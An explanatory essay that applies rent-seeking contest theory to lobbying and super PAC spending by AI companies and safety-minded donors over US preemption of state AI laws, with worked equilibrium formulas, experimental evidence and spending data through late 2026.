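# Rent-seeking contest theory and political spending by AI companies

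## What is rent-seeking, and what are AI companies trying to win?

Rent-seeking is the spending of money, time or talent to win income that depends on a government decision, without producing more of anything. Economists have studied it since the late 1960s, mostly in tariffs, import quotas and licences. Contest theory, a branch of game theory that grew out of the economist Gordon Tullock's work, models it as a game in which no rival gets back what it spends, whether or not it wins. Artificial intelligence has been a large new example since 2023. AI companies, their executives, and donors who fear what those companies are building have put money into American politics while Congress, the White House and the states decide what rules will govern the industry.

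In economics, a rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. Suppose people in a small town buy 40 taxi rides a year at a fare of 10, which just covers the cost of a ride. The town then gives one firm the only taxi licence for the year. The firm raises the fare to 15, sells 20 rides, and earns 5 × 20 = 100 above its costs. It would have kept offering rides at 10, so the whole 100 is rent.

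Economists once measured the damage from such a licence only by the rides that people no longer take. There are 20 of these, worth on average 2.5 more to passengers than they cost to provide, so the loss is 50. Economists left out the 100 that passengers now pay to the firm because it only changes hands. Tullock objected in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) that firms will pay to get the 100, and that the lawyers and lobbyists they hire could have been doing other productive work. He compared this to burglary, in which the stolen money only changes hands but the burglar's tools and the householder's locks are real costs.

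Anne Krueger gave the practice its name in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), a study of import licences. She estimated that rents of several kinds, the largest from import licences, came to about 7% of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone came to about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. Where officials shared out licences by factory size, firms built capacity that they then left idle. Richard Posner, in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1975), assumed that rivals together spend the full value of the prize and that their spending has no useful by-product. If five firms have equal chances at the taxi licence, each will pay up to 20 for its chance, so together they spend 100 and the town loses 150 instead of 50. Contest models drop the first assumption and work out total spending from the rules of the contest.

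### Getting a rent, keeping one, and buying off a threat

The five taxi firms spend to win income they do not yet have, whereas rent protection is spending to keep income that a proposed rule would cut. Suppose the licensed firm earns 100, and a councillor proposes a fare cap that would leave it 40. The firm's stake, V, is the difference between winning and losing, which is 60. The stake would be the same if the firm had earned its profits by building a better taxi. So an AI company that defends profits it earned through good engineering is still a player in a contest, as long as those profits depend on what a government does next.

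Fred McChesney's *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987) describes rent extraction, in which the politician, rather than the firm, moves first by threatening a costly rule and then accepting support for dropping it. In one of McChesney's cases, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to write a rule for used-car dealers. The dealers spent heavily in Washington, and Congress vetoed the rule in 1982. Successful extraction is hard to see from outside because it produces no law.

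It can be hard to tell whether a company gives to an incoming president to gain influence or to avoid harm. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that favours tighter campaign finance law, argues that the AI industry gave to Donald Trump's inaugural committee to gain influence over policy, and got it. But it also describes Trump's second term as openly transactional, and a company facing such a president might give only to avoid being hurt. The payment looks the same on a disclosure form in either case, so only knowing whether the threat or the company's request came first could distinguish the two motives.

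### Is an AI safety rule a rent?

A rule that prevents harm nearly always creates some rents, though the rule itself is not a rent. Suppose a law makes two AI developers pay for independent safety tests, which cost each developer 10 and spare the public an expected harm of 50. The first developer already runs the tests, so the law costs it nothing extra. The second must pay 10 and also loses business worth 5, which goes to the first. The public gains 50, the first developer gains a rent of 5, the second loses 15, and society as a whole is better off by 40.

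The first developer's 5 is income that depends on a government decision, and so is the 15 that the second keeps if it defeats the law. A contest model predicts their spending from these stakes alone. The second developer is merely keeping its own money, while the first seeks a favour, only if the absence of a rule is the natural starting point. Here, the public bears a cost of 50 when there is no rule. Whether either side's lobbying wastes resources is a separate question that depends on how good the rule is.

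The numbers are invented, and people disagree about what they should be. Unions opposed to a bipartisan House draft that would have set federal rules and suspended state ones called it a "giveaway to the AI industry" in a joint statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But the draft's penalties could have been harsher than those in the state laws. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, the draft allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million. A company could therefore have lost money if the federal rules had replaced the state ones.

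### The prize

Preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject, matters most to the companies because states, unlike Congress, have acted on AI. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, counted around 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025. The industry argues that fifty separate sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

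What preemption is worth to a company comes down to a subtraction:

V = (cost of the state rules it would otherwise face) − (cost of the federal rules that replace them)

If Congress overrides state laws and replaces them with nothing, the second term is zero and V is at its maximum. If Congress passes serious federal duties, V shrinks, and it could turn negative for a company with few dealings in the strict states. Under "floor" preemption, states may still go further than the federal law, so the strictest state rules survive and a company saves little beyond the effort of tracking the weaker ones. The size of the prize therefore depends heavily on the kind of preemption, which is why so much of the fight is over drafting.

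Liability, or who pays when an AI system causes damage, is another part of the prize. A plan for the next Senate from Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, would hold developers liable for their products and make independent evaluation mandatory (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Licensing would go further, since a developer would need permission before releasing a powerful model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Licensing comes closest to the taxi case, because a licence that only large firms can afford keeps small ones out, though it may also keep out dangerous models. No licensing law exists, but the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, has a related provision. It would let a cabinet secretary restrict an advanced model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day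 for defying an order (Trahan's office, 2026, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*). The same clause would make this the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on those grounds, so developers would gain some certainty along with the new risk of restrictions and fines.

Export controls on AI chips divide the industry in another way. Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, loses its sales in China, while American developers benefit because the controls hold back their Chinese rivals. Anthropic has argued for strict controls, and Van Hollen's plan would strengthen them. Data-centre rules affect how quickly and cheaply anyone can build. Public opposition is strong, and the Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data-centre construction in their area. Congress has done little about the issue. In late September, a measure on the electricity costs of AI was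 the only AI legislation with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

### Where preemption stands in early December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have done so from the 2025 budget bill, and in December 2025 lawmakers kept another out of the annual defence bill (Axios, *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, 2025). A coalition of technology companies had pushed for the second measure with the backing of the White House's AI chief, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

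The White House then tried to act alone. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House released a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which traces these steps, notes that none of them is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to preempt state law.

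Pressure had effects even without a ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version built around notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the old one. The companies affected won part of the prize without an act of Congress.

In June the White House offered Congress online safety laws in exchange for a block on state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). That month Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill with a three-year preemption clause (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and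 incident reporting. It would not affect general law, protections for minors or rules for users of AI. The bill went to committee on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the bill with floor preemption, under which stronger state laws would stand. In the same week John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader for a "day-one plan" on AI. The letter from Hickenlooper's office (2026) also suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Hickenlooper counts at most 56 Democratic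 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes, so a federal standard still requires a bargain between the parties. The companies that wanted preemption without conditions have probably missed their best chance for two years.

### The two camps

The light-touch camp wants few rules and one federal standard. Its main vehicle is Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) lists donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Brockman gave as an individual, not on behalf of OpenAI. Innovation Council Action,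 a newer group, wants the same policies, and Meta founded super PACs in 2025 for state races. The guardrails camp wants stronger safety rules and centers on Public First Action, a nonprofit with several affiliated PACs led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million. Carson says employees of OpenAI and Google have also given, so a company's workers may be funding the camp its executives oppose.

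The two camps disagree less about policy than their advertisements suggest. Carson accepts preemption as natural if Washington adopts a comprehensive federal approach. Leading the Future supports the version of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of advanced AI, that the governor signed after she had its reporting duties and penalties weakened. But it spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had pushed the stricter version. The camps are fighting over how strict the rules will be, rather than simply whether to have any.

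### Three channels for the money

Companies can spend money to influence policy through registered lobbying, super PACs and nonprofits, and federal law requires different disclosures for each. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers lobbying, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates election spending.

| Channel | What the money buys | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
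| Registered lobbying | Staff and hired firms who press officials directly | Quarterly reports with total spending, the lobbyists' names, the bills and issues, and the chambers or agencies they contacted | Which officials they met, which side they argued, how much they spent on each bill |
| Super PAC | Advertising and other election spending independent of candidates | Every donor of more than $200 a year, and each large outlay for or against a candidate within 24 or 48 hours | The people behind a donor that is itself a nonprofit or a shell company |
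| Advocacy nonprofit (a "501(c)(4)") | Issue advertising, lobbying, and election work as long as politics is not its main purpose | A yearly tax return with total income and spending, often after the election, plus FEC reports on outright election advertising | The names of most donors |

A nonprofit can give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as its donor but not the people who funded the nonprofit. Critics call this dark money. Public First Action does not name its donors, and Anthropic's gift became public because Anthropic announced it. A spokesman told CNBC that the gift may pay only for educating the public about AI policy, but a restricted gift can free other money for elections. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, so neither camp's finances are fully open. Any total for the contest, including the more than $200 million that the two groups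 said they had raised by mid-2026, leaves out donations that nobody has to report.

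## How much of a prize does a contest model predict will be spent?

A contest model calculates total spending from what winning is worth to each player, how many players there are, and how their spending turns into chances of winning. Tullock supplied the usual formula for the chances in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980):

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

Economists call a formula of this kind a contest success function. Here pᵢ is player i's chance of winning, xᵢ is what player i spends, n is the number of players, and r is the decisiveness of the contest. At r = 1 the contest works like a raffle, so a firm that holds 20 of the 30 tickets has a 67% chance of winning. With the same lead of 20 to 10, its chance is 80% at r = 2 and 59% at r = 0.5. At r = 0 spending has no effect on the chance of winning.

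Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, call Tullock's formula and its generalisations by far the most popular choice for contests with a finite number of players. Stergios Skaperdas derived the whole family from a short list of axioms in 1996. Neither fact shows that elections or committee votes follow the formula. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021), in *From Monopoly to Competition*, interpret r as a measure of how well the person awarding the prize can observe each player's effort. If that person observes effort poorly, a big lead in spending produces only a small lead in the odds of winning.

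### Equal stakes

Suppose two taxi firms compete for a licence worth 100 to each, and r = 1. If each spends 10, a firm that raises its spending to 11 increases its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. That increase is worth 2.4 and costs 1, so the firm gains by spending more. If each spends 25, a firm that raises its spending to 26 gains 0.98 at a cost of 1, and a firm that cuts its spending to 24 saves 1 but loses 1.02. Neither firm can do better by changing only its own spending. A set of choices with this property is a Nash equilibrium, and each player's choice in it is a best response to the others' choices.

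The general solution takes a little calculus. Player i wants the largest possible expected profit, pᵢV − xᵢ. Write S for the sum of all the xʳ terms. One more dollar from player i then raises its expected winnings by

V × r xᵢʳ⁻¹ (S − xᵢʳ) / S²

and the player stops spending where this equals 1, the cost of the dollar. Identical players all spend the same amount x, so S = nxʳ and the expression shrinks to r(n−1)V / (n²x). Setting it equal to 1 gives

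spending per player = r(n−1)V / n²

total spending = r(n−1)V / n

*Rent Seeking*, a survey of the theory by Hillman and Long (2017), gives the same total. Rent dissipation, the share of the prize that the players spend, is therefore r(n−1)/n. At r = 1, two players together spend half the prize and ten players spend 90% of it. Posner's five taxi firms would spend 16 each instead of 20, and the town would lose 130 instead of 150. Dissipation is partial when total spending is less than the prize, as in these examples, and full when it equals the prize. Spending more than the prize is called over-dissipation.

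Total spending rises with the number of players because a player's extra tickets dilute the ones it already holds, and this matters less to a firm with a tenth of the tickets than to a firm with half. Profit falls as players join. When r = 1, each of ten firms spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance at 100, which leaves an expected profit of 1. If r is below 1, the share of the prize spent approaches r as the number of players grows, so at r = 0.5 the players never spend more than half the prize.

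*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) finds the same fraction, (n−1)/n, in a different model, where candidates take costly actions to prove a hidden quality, as students do when they collect degrees. With a single prize and simple assumptions about how quality varies, the candidates waste exactly (n−1)/n of what they stand to gain. Waste rises with the number of candidates and falls with the number of prizes.

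The equal-stakes solution holds only while r is at most n/(n−1), which is 2 for two players and about 1.11 for ten. At that limit the players together spend the whole prize. Above it, the formula no longer works. For two firms at r = 3, it has each firm spend 75 for an even chance at 100, so each would do better to spend nothing. But if one firm spent nothing, the other could win with a token sum, and the first would then have reason to spend again. The only equilibria are ones in which the firms choose their amounts at random, so that neither can predict what the other will spend.

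Even when players choose their spending at random, over-dissipation (total spending above the value of the prize) does not occur on average. Any player can guarantee itself zero by staying out, so no player's expected spending exceeds its expected winnings. The players' expected winnings add up to one prize, so their expected total spending cannot exceed that prize. If real players spend more than the prize on average, they are making mistakes or care about something other than the prize.

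### Unequal stakes

Now let the licence be worth 300 to one firm, which already owns a fleet, and 100 to the other. Keep r = 1. Write X for the total that both firms spend. One more dollar raises player i's expected winnings by Vᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/X, so each player stops where

X = Vᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Both firms face the same total, which means V₁(1 − p₁) = V₂(1 − p₂). With two players, 1 − p₁ is just p₂, so the chances of winning are in proportion to the stakes:

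p₁ = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

X = V₁V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)

The firm with the stake of 300 wins 75% of the time, and total spending is 300 × 0.25 = 75. At r = 1, each firm's share of the spending equals its chance of winning, so the firms spend 56.25 and 18.75. The favourite, the firm with the larger stake, expects a profit of 168.75, and the underdog expects 6.25.

Two firms with stakes of 200 each would spend 100 in total, compared with 75 if their stakes were 300 and 100. Unequal stakes lower spending because the underdog has little reason to spend on a contest it will probably lose, and the favourite then has less to beat. The total stays below the underdog's stake whatever the favourite stands to gain. If the favourite's stake trebles from 300 to 900, total spending rises only from 75 to 90. With more than two players, a player stays out if its stake is no more than the others' total spending.

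Spending in the model depends mostly on the smaller of the two stakes, so the model predicts that an industry with a large stake will spend only a small fraction of it when its opponent has little to gain. The common comparison of an industry's political spending with its own stake is therefore a weak test of the theory.

### When the higher spender always wins

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins and the others lose what they paid. Suppose again that a licence is worth 100 to each of two firms. If one firm plans to spend 40, the other will spend 41. If both keep raising their spending towards 100, each would rather drop out. So each firm picks an amount at random, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. A firm that spends 60 against such a rival wins 60% of the time, so its average gain is 60 − 60 = 0, and the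 same holds for any other amount up to 100. Each firm spends 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the licence.

On average, two players therefore spend as much in total as the prize is worth, whereas in the raffle they would spend half that. Hillman and Long note that average total spending equals the prize for any number of players with equal stakes. Spending varies widely, though, and in half of such two-player contests the firms together spend more than the prize.

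Unequal stakes also cut spending here, and more sharply. Arye Hillman and John Riley worked out this case in 1989, and Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries proved in 1996 that there is only one equilibrium with two players. If the stakes are 300 and 100, the favourite never needs to spend more than 100, because the underdog never will. The favourite picks an amount at random between 0 and 100, so it spends 50 on average. The underdog spends nothing two-thirds of the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range, so it averages 16.67. Together they spend 66.67 on average, and the favourite wins five-sixths of the time.

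That total is lower than the raffle's 75, so a more decisive contest does not always lead to more spending. Switching from a raffle to a contest that the higher spender always wins doubles the total between equals, from 50 to 100, but it can reduce the total between unequal contestants because the underdog can no longer win while being outspent.

All this assumes that players know each other's stakes. Hillman and Long also analyze an all-pay auction in which each player knows its own stake but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each player spends half the square of its own stake, so a player with a stake of 1 spends 0.5 and one with a stake of 0.5 spends 0.125. On average the two spend a third between them, which is half the average value of the higher stake.

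A player may also not know how many rivals it has. When r is below 1, that uncertainty lowers total spending compared with a contest that has the same average number of players but in which they know how many there are. When r is above 1, the uncertainty can raise total spending. Hillman and Long report one special case in which the players spend the entire prize.

### When influence gets more expensive

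In the models so far, each unit of effort costs the same however much a player buys. In politics, each additional unit of influence probably costs more than the last. The first lobbyist a company hires may have the best contacts in Congress, and the tenth television advertisement in an evening reaches people who have seen the other nine.

*Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments* (Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy, 2014) analyzes how spending changes at r = 1 when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. In equilibrium, each player's effort multiplied by the cost of one more unit equals V(n−1)/n². With four players and a prize of 80, this is 15. If effort e costs e, each player chooses 15, and the four spend 60, or 75% of the prize. If effort costs e²/30, one more unit costs e/15, so e²/15 = 15. Each player still chooses 15 but pays only 7.5, so the four spend 30,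 or 37.5% of the prize.

The squared cost halves predicted spending because a player that doubles its money gets only about 1.4 times the effort. Measured in money, this is a Tullock contest with r = 0.5, where the low r represents the falling return on money. With four players, the formula r(n−1)/n then gives spending of 37.5% of the prize.

When only rank matters, higher costs do not reduce the share of the prize that is wasted. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a steeper cost of signalling leaves that share unchanged, because all candidates signal less but the stronger one still has to outdo the weaker one. The same is true of an all-pay auction in which the players have equal stakes and equal cost curves. They buy less influence, but they still spend until their expected profit is zero.

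### What people do in the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know what each player spent and almost never know its stake, but in an experiment they set the stake themselves. Millner and Pratt ran the first test of Tullock's contest in 1989. They paired up subjects, changed the pairs from round to round, and offered each pair a prize of $8 at r = 1. The model predicts that each subject spends $2. Subjects spent significantly more on average, and the amounts varied widely between individuals.

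Most later experiments also found overspending. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) surveys 30 studies of raffle-type contests between players with equal stakes. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than predicted, by 10% to 256%, and the median study found an excess of 72%. At that rate, two players predicted to spend a combined 50% of the prize would spend 86%, and four players predicted to spend 75% would spend 129%.

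In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) varied only the number of players. In each of ten rounds, subjects received 1,200 tokens and could spend any number of them on a chance to win a prize of 1,000 tokens. After every round, the computer reshuffled the groups, and subjects saw the total spent by the others in their group. The experimenters paid subjects for one randomly chosen round, at 100 tokens to the dollar.

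| Players in the group | Predicted spending each | Actual spending each | Predicted total, share of prize | Actual total, share of prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 50% | 66% |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 75% | 120% |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 89% | 293% |

In the model, each person spends less as the group grows, but these subjects barely cut back. Groups of nine spent $29.35 on average to win $10. Against rivals who behave like that, the most profitable choice is to spend nothing. Experience did not help much. In pairs, 65% of the changes between rounds moved subjects towards the more profitable amount, but in groups of nine only 49% did, which is no better than chance.

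Part of the explanation is error, which pushes spending up when people have a lot to spend. A confused subject who picks an amount at random will spend half of the budget on average. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, with four players and a predicted spend of 22.5, subjects with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average and those with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. In the two studies that found no significant overspending, subjects had small budgets relative to the prize. However, a later analysis of the same 30 experiments, reported in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024), found that overspending rises with the budget only up to a point and then falls.

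Some people also like to win. When Sheremeta offered subjects a contest with a prize of zero, more than 40% still paid to take part, and those who paid more in that contest also tended to pay more when there was a real prize.

Overspending also depends on whether one player wins the whole prize, as in a raffle, or the players share it. Tullock's formula can give either each player's chance of winning or each player's share, and the predicted effort is the same in both cases if players care only about average profit. Chowdhury and colleagues tested both versions with four players and a prize of 80. When each extra unit of effort cost more than the last, effort exceeded the prediction by about three times as much in the raffle as when subjects split the prize in proportion to effort. Rising costs did not reduce overspending in the raffle. They discouraged the most aggressive subjects, but they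 also made small efforts cheap, and people who might otherwise have sat out joined in.

Experiments support the direction of the predictions much better than the amounts. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reviews the wider literature and finds support for the main predictions, which are that total spending rises with the size of the prize and the number of players, and falls when one player is much stronger than another. A company that spends its own money and employs people to check its calculations is probably less prone to error than a student with ten dollars at stake. Its executives may enjoy winning just as much, though, and the experiments give no reason to think that a large budget makes people careful.

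### What the assumptions mean for AI companies

The number of players depends on the prize. If Washington created a small number of licences to release advanced models, each developer would compete against every other, so each would count as a player. Preemption benefits all the companies that want it, whichever of them paid, so that contest has roughly two sides, the light-touch camp and the guardrails camp. The two-player formulas apply to it if each camp acts as one player.

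If, for illustration, a win were worth $1 billion to the light-touch camp, the predictions for total spending would differ by a factor of nearly twenty.

| Assumption | Predicted total spending |
|---|---|
| Two camps, equal stakes of $1 billion, r = 1 | $500 million |
| The same, but r = 0.5 or the cost of influence rises as in the example above | $250 million |
| The same, but the higher spender always wins | $1 billion on average |
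| The guardrails camp's stake is only $100 million, r = 1 | $91 million |
| The guardrails camp's stake is only $100 million, and the higher spender always wins | $55 million on average |
| Ten developers compete for one licence worth $1 billion to each, r = 1 | $900 million |

The low values of r look more plausible for a federal statute. A preemption bill needs the consent of many people in Congress as well as the president, and money competes with pressure from voters, unions and state officials at every step. The people who decide also cannot easily tell how much support a given advertising campaign produced. An executive order is closer to the high end, since one president and a few advisers decide and they know who gave to the inaugural committee. Hillman and Long similarly argue that rent-seeking is easier where only a ruler and a close entourage need persuading than where groups of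 legislators do.

The stakes are the least certain input. An AI company can roughly estimate what state rules would cost it. For a camp that spends because it fears dangerous AI, the stake is whatever its donors would pay to win, which doesn't appear on any balance sheet. If the light-touch camp believed its opponents' stake was $100 million, the model predicts it would spend about $83 million. If it learned the stake was $1 billion, it would spend $250 million, even though preemption was worth the same to the companies as before.

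Both camps can take money from anonymous donors, so neither knows how many people fund the other or how much more they could give. At low r, the theory suggests that this uncertainty reduces spending.

Whether the camps would overspend as people did in the laboratory depends partly on the kind of prize they are fighting for. A House race has one winner, like a raffle. The strictness of a federal standard can fall anywhere between what the two camps want, so each may get part of the prize. In the experiments, people who shared a prize spent closer to the predicted amounts. So in theory, campaign spending is more likely to exceed the models' predictions than spending on drafting a bill.

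## Why do AI companies spend so little compared with what is at stake?

In 1972 Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns cost about $200 million, while federal spending and regulation put hundreds of billions at stake. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found that this gap, which economists now call Tullock's puzzle, persisted in the 2000 elections. Defence firms and people connected with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties that year, and the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. Crop producers gave $3.3 million and received $22.1 billion in federal loans and price supports.

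Legal limits did not keep donations low. Companies and unions give to candidates through committees called PACs. A PAC could give each candidate up to $10,000 per election cycle, but the average gift was $1,700 and only 4% of gifts came near the limit. Four in ten of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had no PAC.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent $3.1 million in 2025, more than four times its 2024 total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold in 2025. It had spent only about $600,000 between December 2022 and the end of 2023, according to totals from Issue One, a nonprofit that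 wants tighter rules on money in politics.

| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2024 | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | 1.25 |
| Meta | about 24 | 26.29 | 5.99 |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives OpenAI's 2024 figure, Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* gives Meta's 2025 figure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives the 2026 figures. The 2024 figures for Anthropic and Meta are calculated from their reported growth rates. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but Meta still spends more than Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia combined. Meta had 89 lobbyists in 2025, about one for every six members of Congress.

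*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026), from the reporting arm of a government watchdog, puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million for the same quarter, up 22% from the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the table's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO evidently counts spending that the table leaves out, so its figures are better for following the trend than for extending the table.

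Lobbying reports also leave out some of the most valuable contact between companies and government. Nvidia's lobbying budget doesn't include the time of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who met Trump several times in 2025. Trump relaxed the ban on selling Nvidia's advanced chips to China in July and lifted it in December. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites an estimate that the ban had cost Nvidia $50 billion in sales, about ten thousand times its lobbying budget that year. No one outside the White House knows how much the lobbying affected the decision.

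### Election money pledged, raised and spent

Published totals for AI election money differ widely because some count promised donations, others count money committees have received, and others count money they have spent. When the super PAC Leading the Future launched in 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman were each expected to give $50 million. The group later said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Lieu's website. But its filing showed $50.3 million, the news site NOTUS reported. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife had each given $12.5 million, which together was half of the expected amount. A group's own total can also include gifts to its nonprofit arm.

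| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Raised by its super PACs, as of July 2026 | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Spent by its super PACs, as of July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Spent for or against candidates by 11 November 2026 | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |

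The July figures come from the election-money tracker of Molly White's newsletter, *Citation Needed*. They show that Public First's super PACs had spent more than twice what they had raised, probably because large expenditures appear in filings sooner than donations do. The November figures come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026).

The two final totals add up to $62.8 million, but White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. White includes AI groups outside the two networks, which explains part of the gap. The lower count may also miss some late spending. It puts spending by Leading the Future's Republican arm on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, at $2.3 million, while Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*,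 reports $4.8 million from two linked super PACs.

By either count, the groups spent less than half of what AI companies and their leading backers had given. The Campaign Legal Center put those gifts at more than $180 million by late September 2026, including gifts to nonprofits. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

These are small sums for the companies. Meta's $26 million of lobbying in 2025 was about 0.013% of its revenue of roughly $200 billion. OpenAI's $3 million was 0.0006% of its $500 billion valuation in October 2025. The $79 million from AI super PACs was about 2% of the nearly $4 billion of outside election spending counted in PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026).

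### Donors who are not looking for a return

Ansolabehere and colleagues think Tullock's comparison is misleading because most donors give as a way of taking part in politics, not as an investment. Individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the roughly $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections. About 21 million people gave an average of about $115 each, and hardly any of them could have expected a profit. People give more as their incomes rise, much as they spend more on other things they enjoy, and campaign giving had not grown as a share of the economy in a century.

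This explanation fits AI election money less well, because a handful of people supplied most of one camp's funds. Andreessen and Horowitz eventually gave Leading the Future $25 million each. A rich person may give $25 million for the same reasons that others give $115, so the size of the gifts does not reveal the motive. How the group spent the money is better evidence. Ansolabehere and colleagues report that business PACs give more to candidates who are likely to win, while individuals and ideological groups do not. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, as Stan notes. This suggests that the group was acting like a business and buying goodwill from future members of Congress.

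Participation also cannot explain lobbying. Companies pay for it out of their own budgets and hire professionals to work on particular bills. If a company expected another dollar of lobbying to earn it more than a dollar, it would have good reason to spend more.

### Why so few donors use money at scale

In a 2019 essay, the writer Scott Alexander noted that Americans had spent $5 billion on the 2018 elections and $12 billion on almonds that year. He asked why the oil industry, with sales of $500 billion, would not spend 2% of that on electing friendly politicians, but he never found a good answer.

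He returned to the question in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after talking to political consultants. They told him that candidates prefer money given to them directly, which the law caps at $7,000 per donor, so a group needs many committed and fairly wealthy supporters to raise much of it. A billionaire can give a super PAC any amount, but candidates value that money less. Most PACs had settled for buying goodwill cheaply. They gave to incumbents who were sure to win and to both sides in close races, hoping that lawmakers would take their calls first.

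The crypto industry broke the pattern in 2024 with Fairshake, a super PAC that raised $260 million. Alexander could not explain why the oil, firearms and defence industries had never tried the same thing. He expected Leading the Future to repeat Fairshake's success, but argued that opponents can afford to fight back when so little money is involved.

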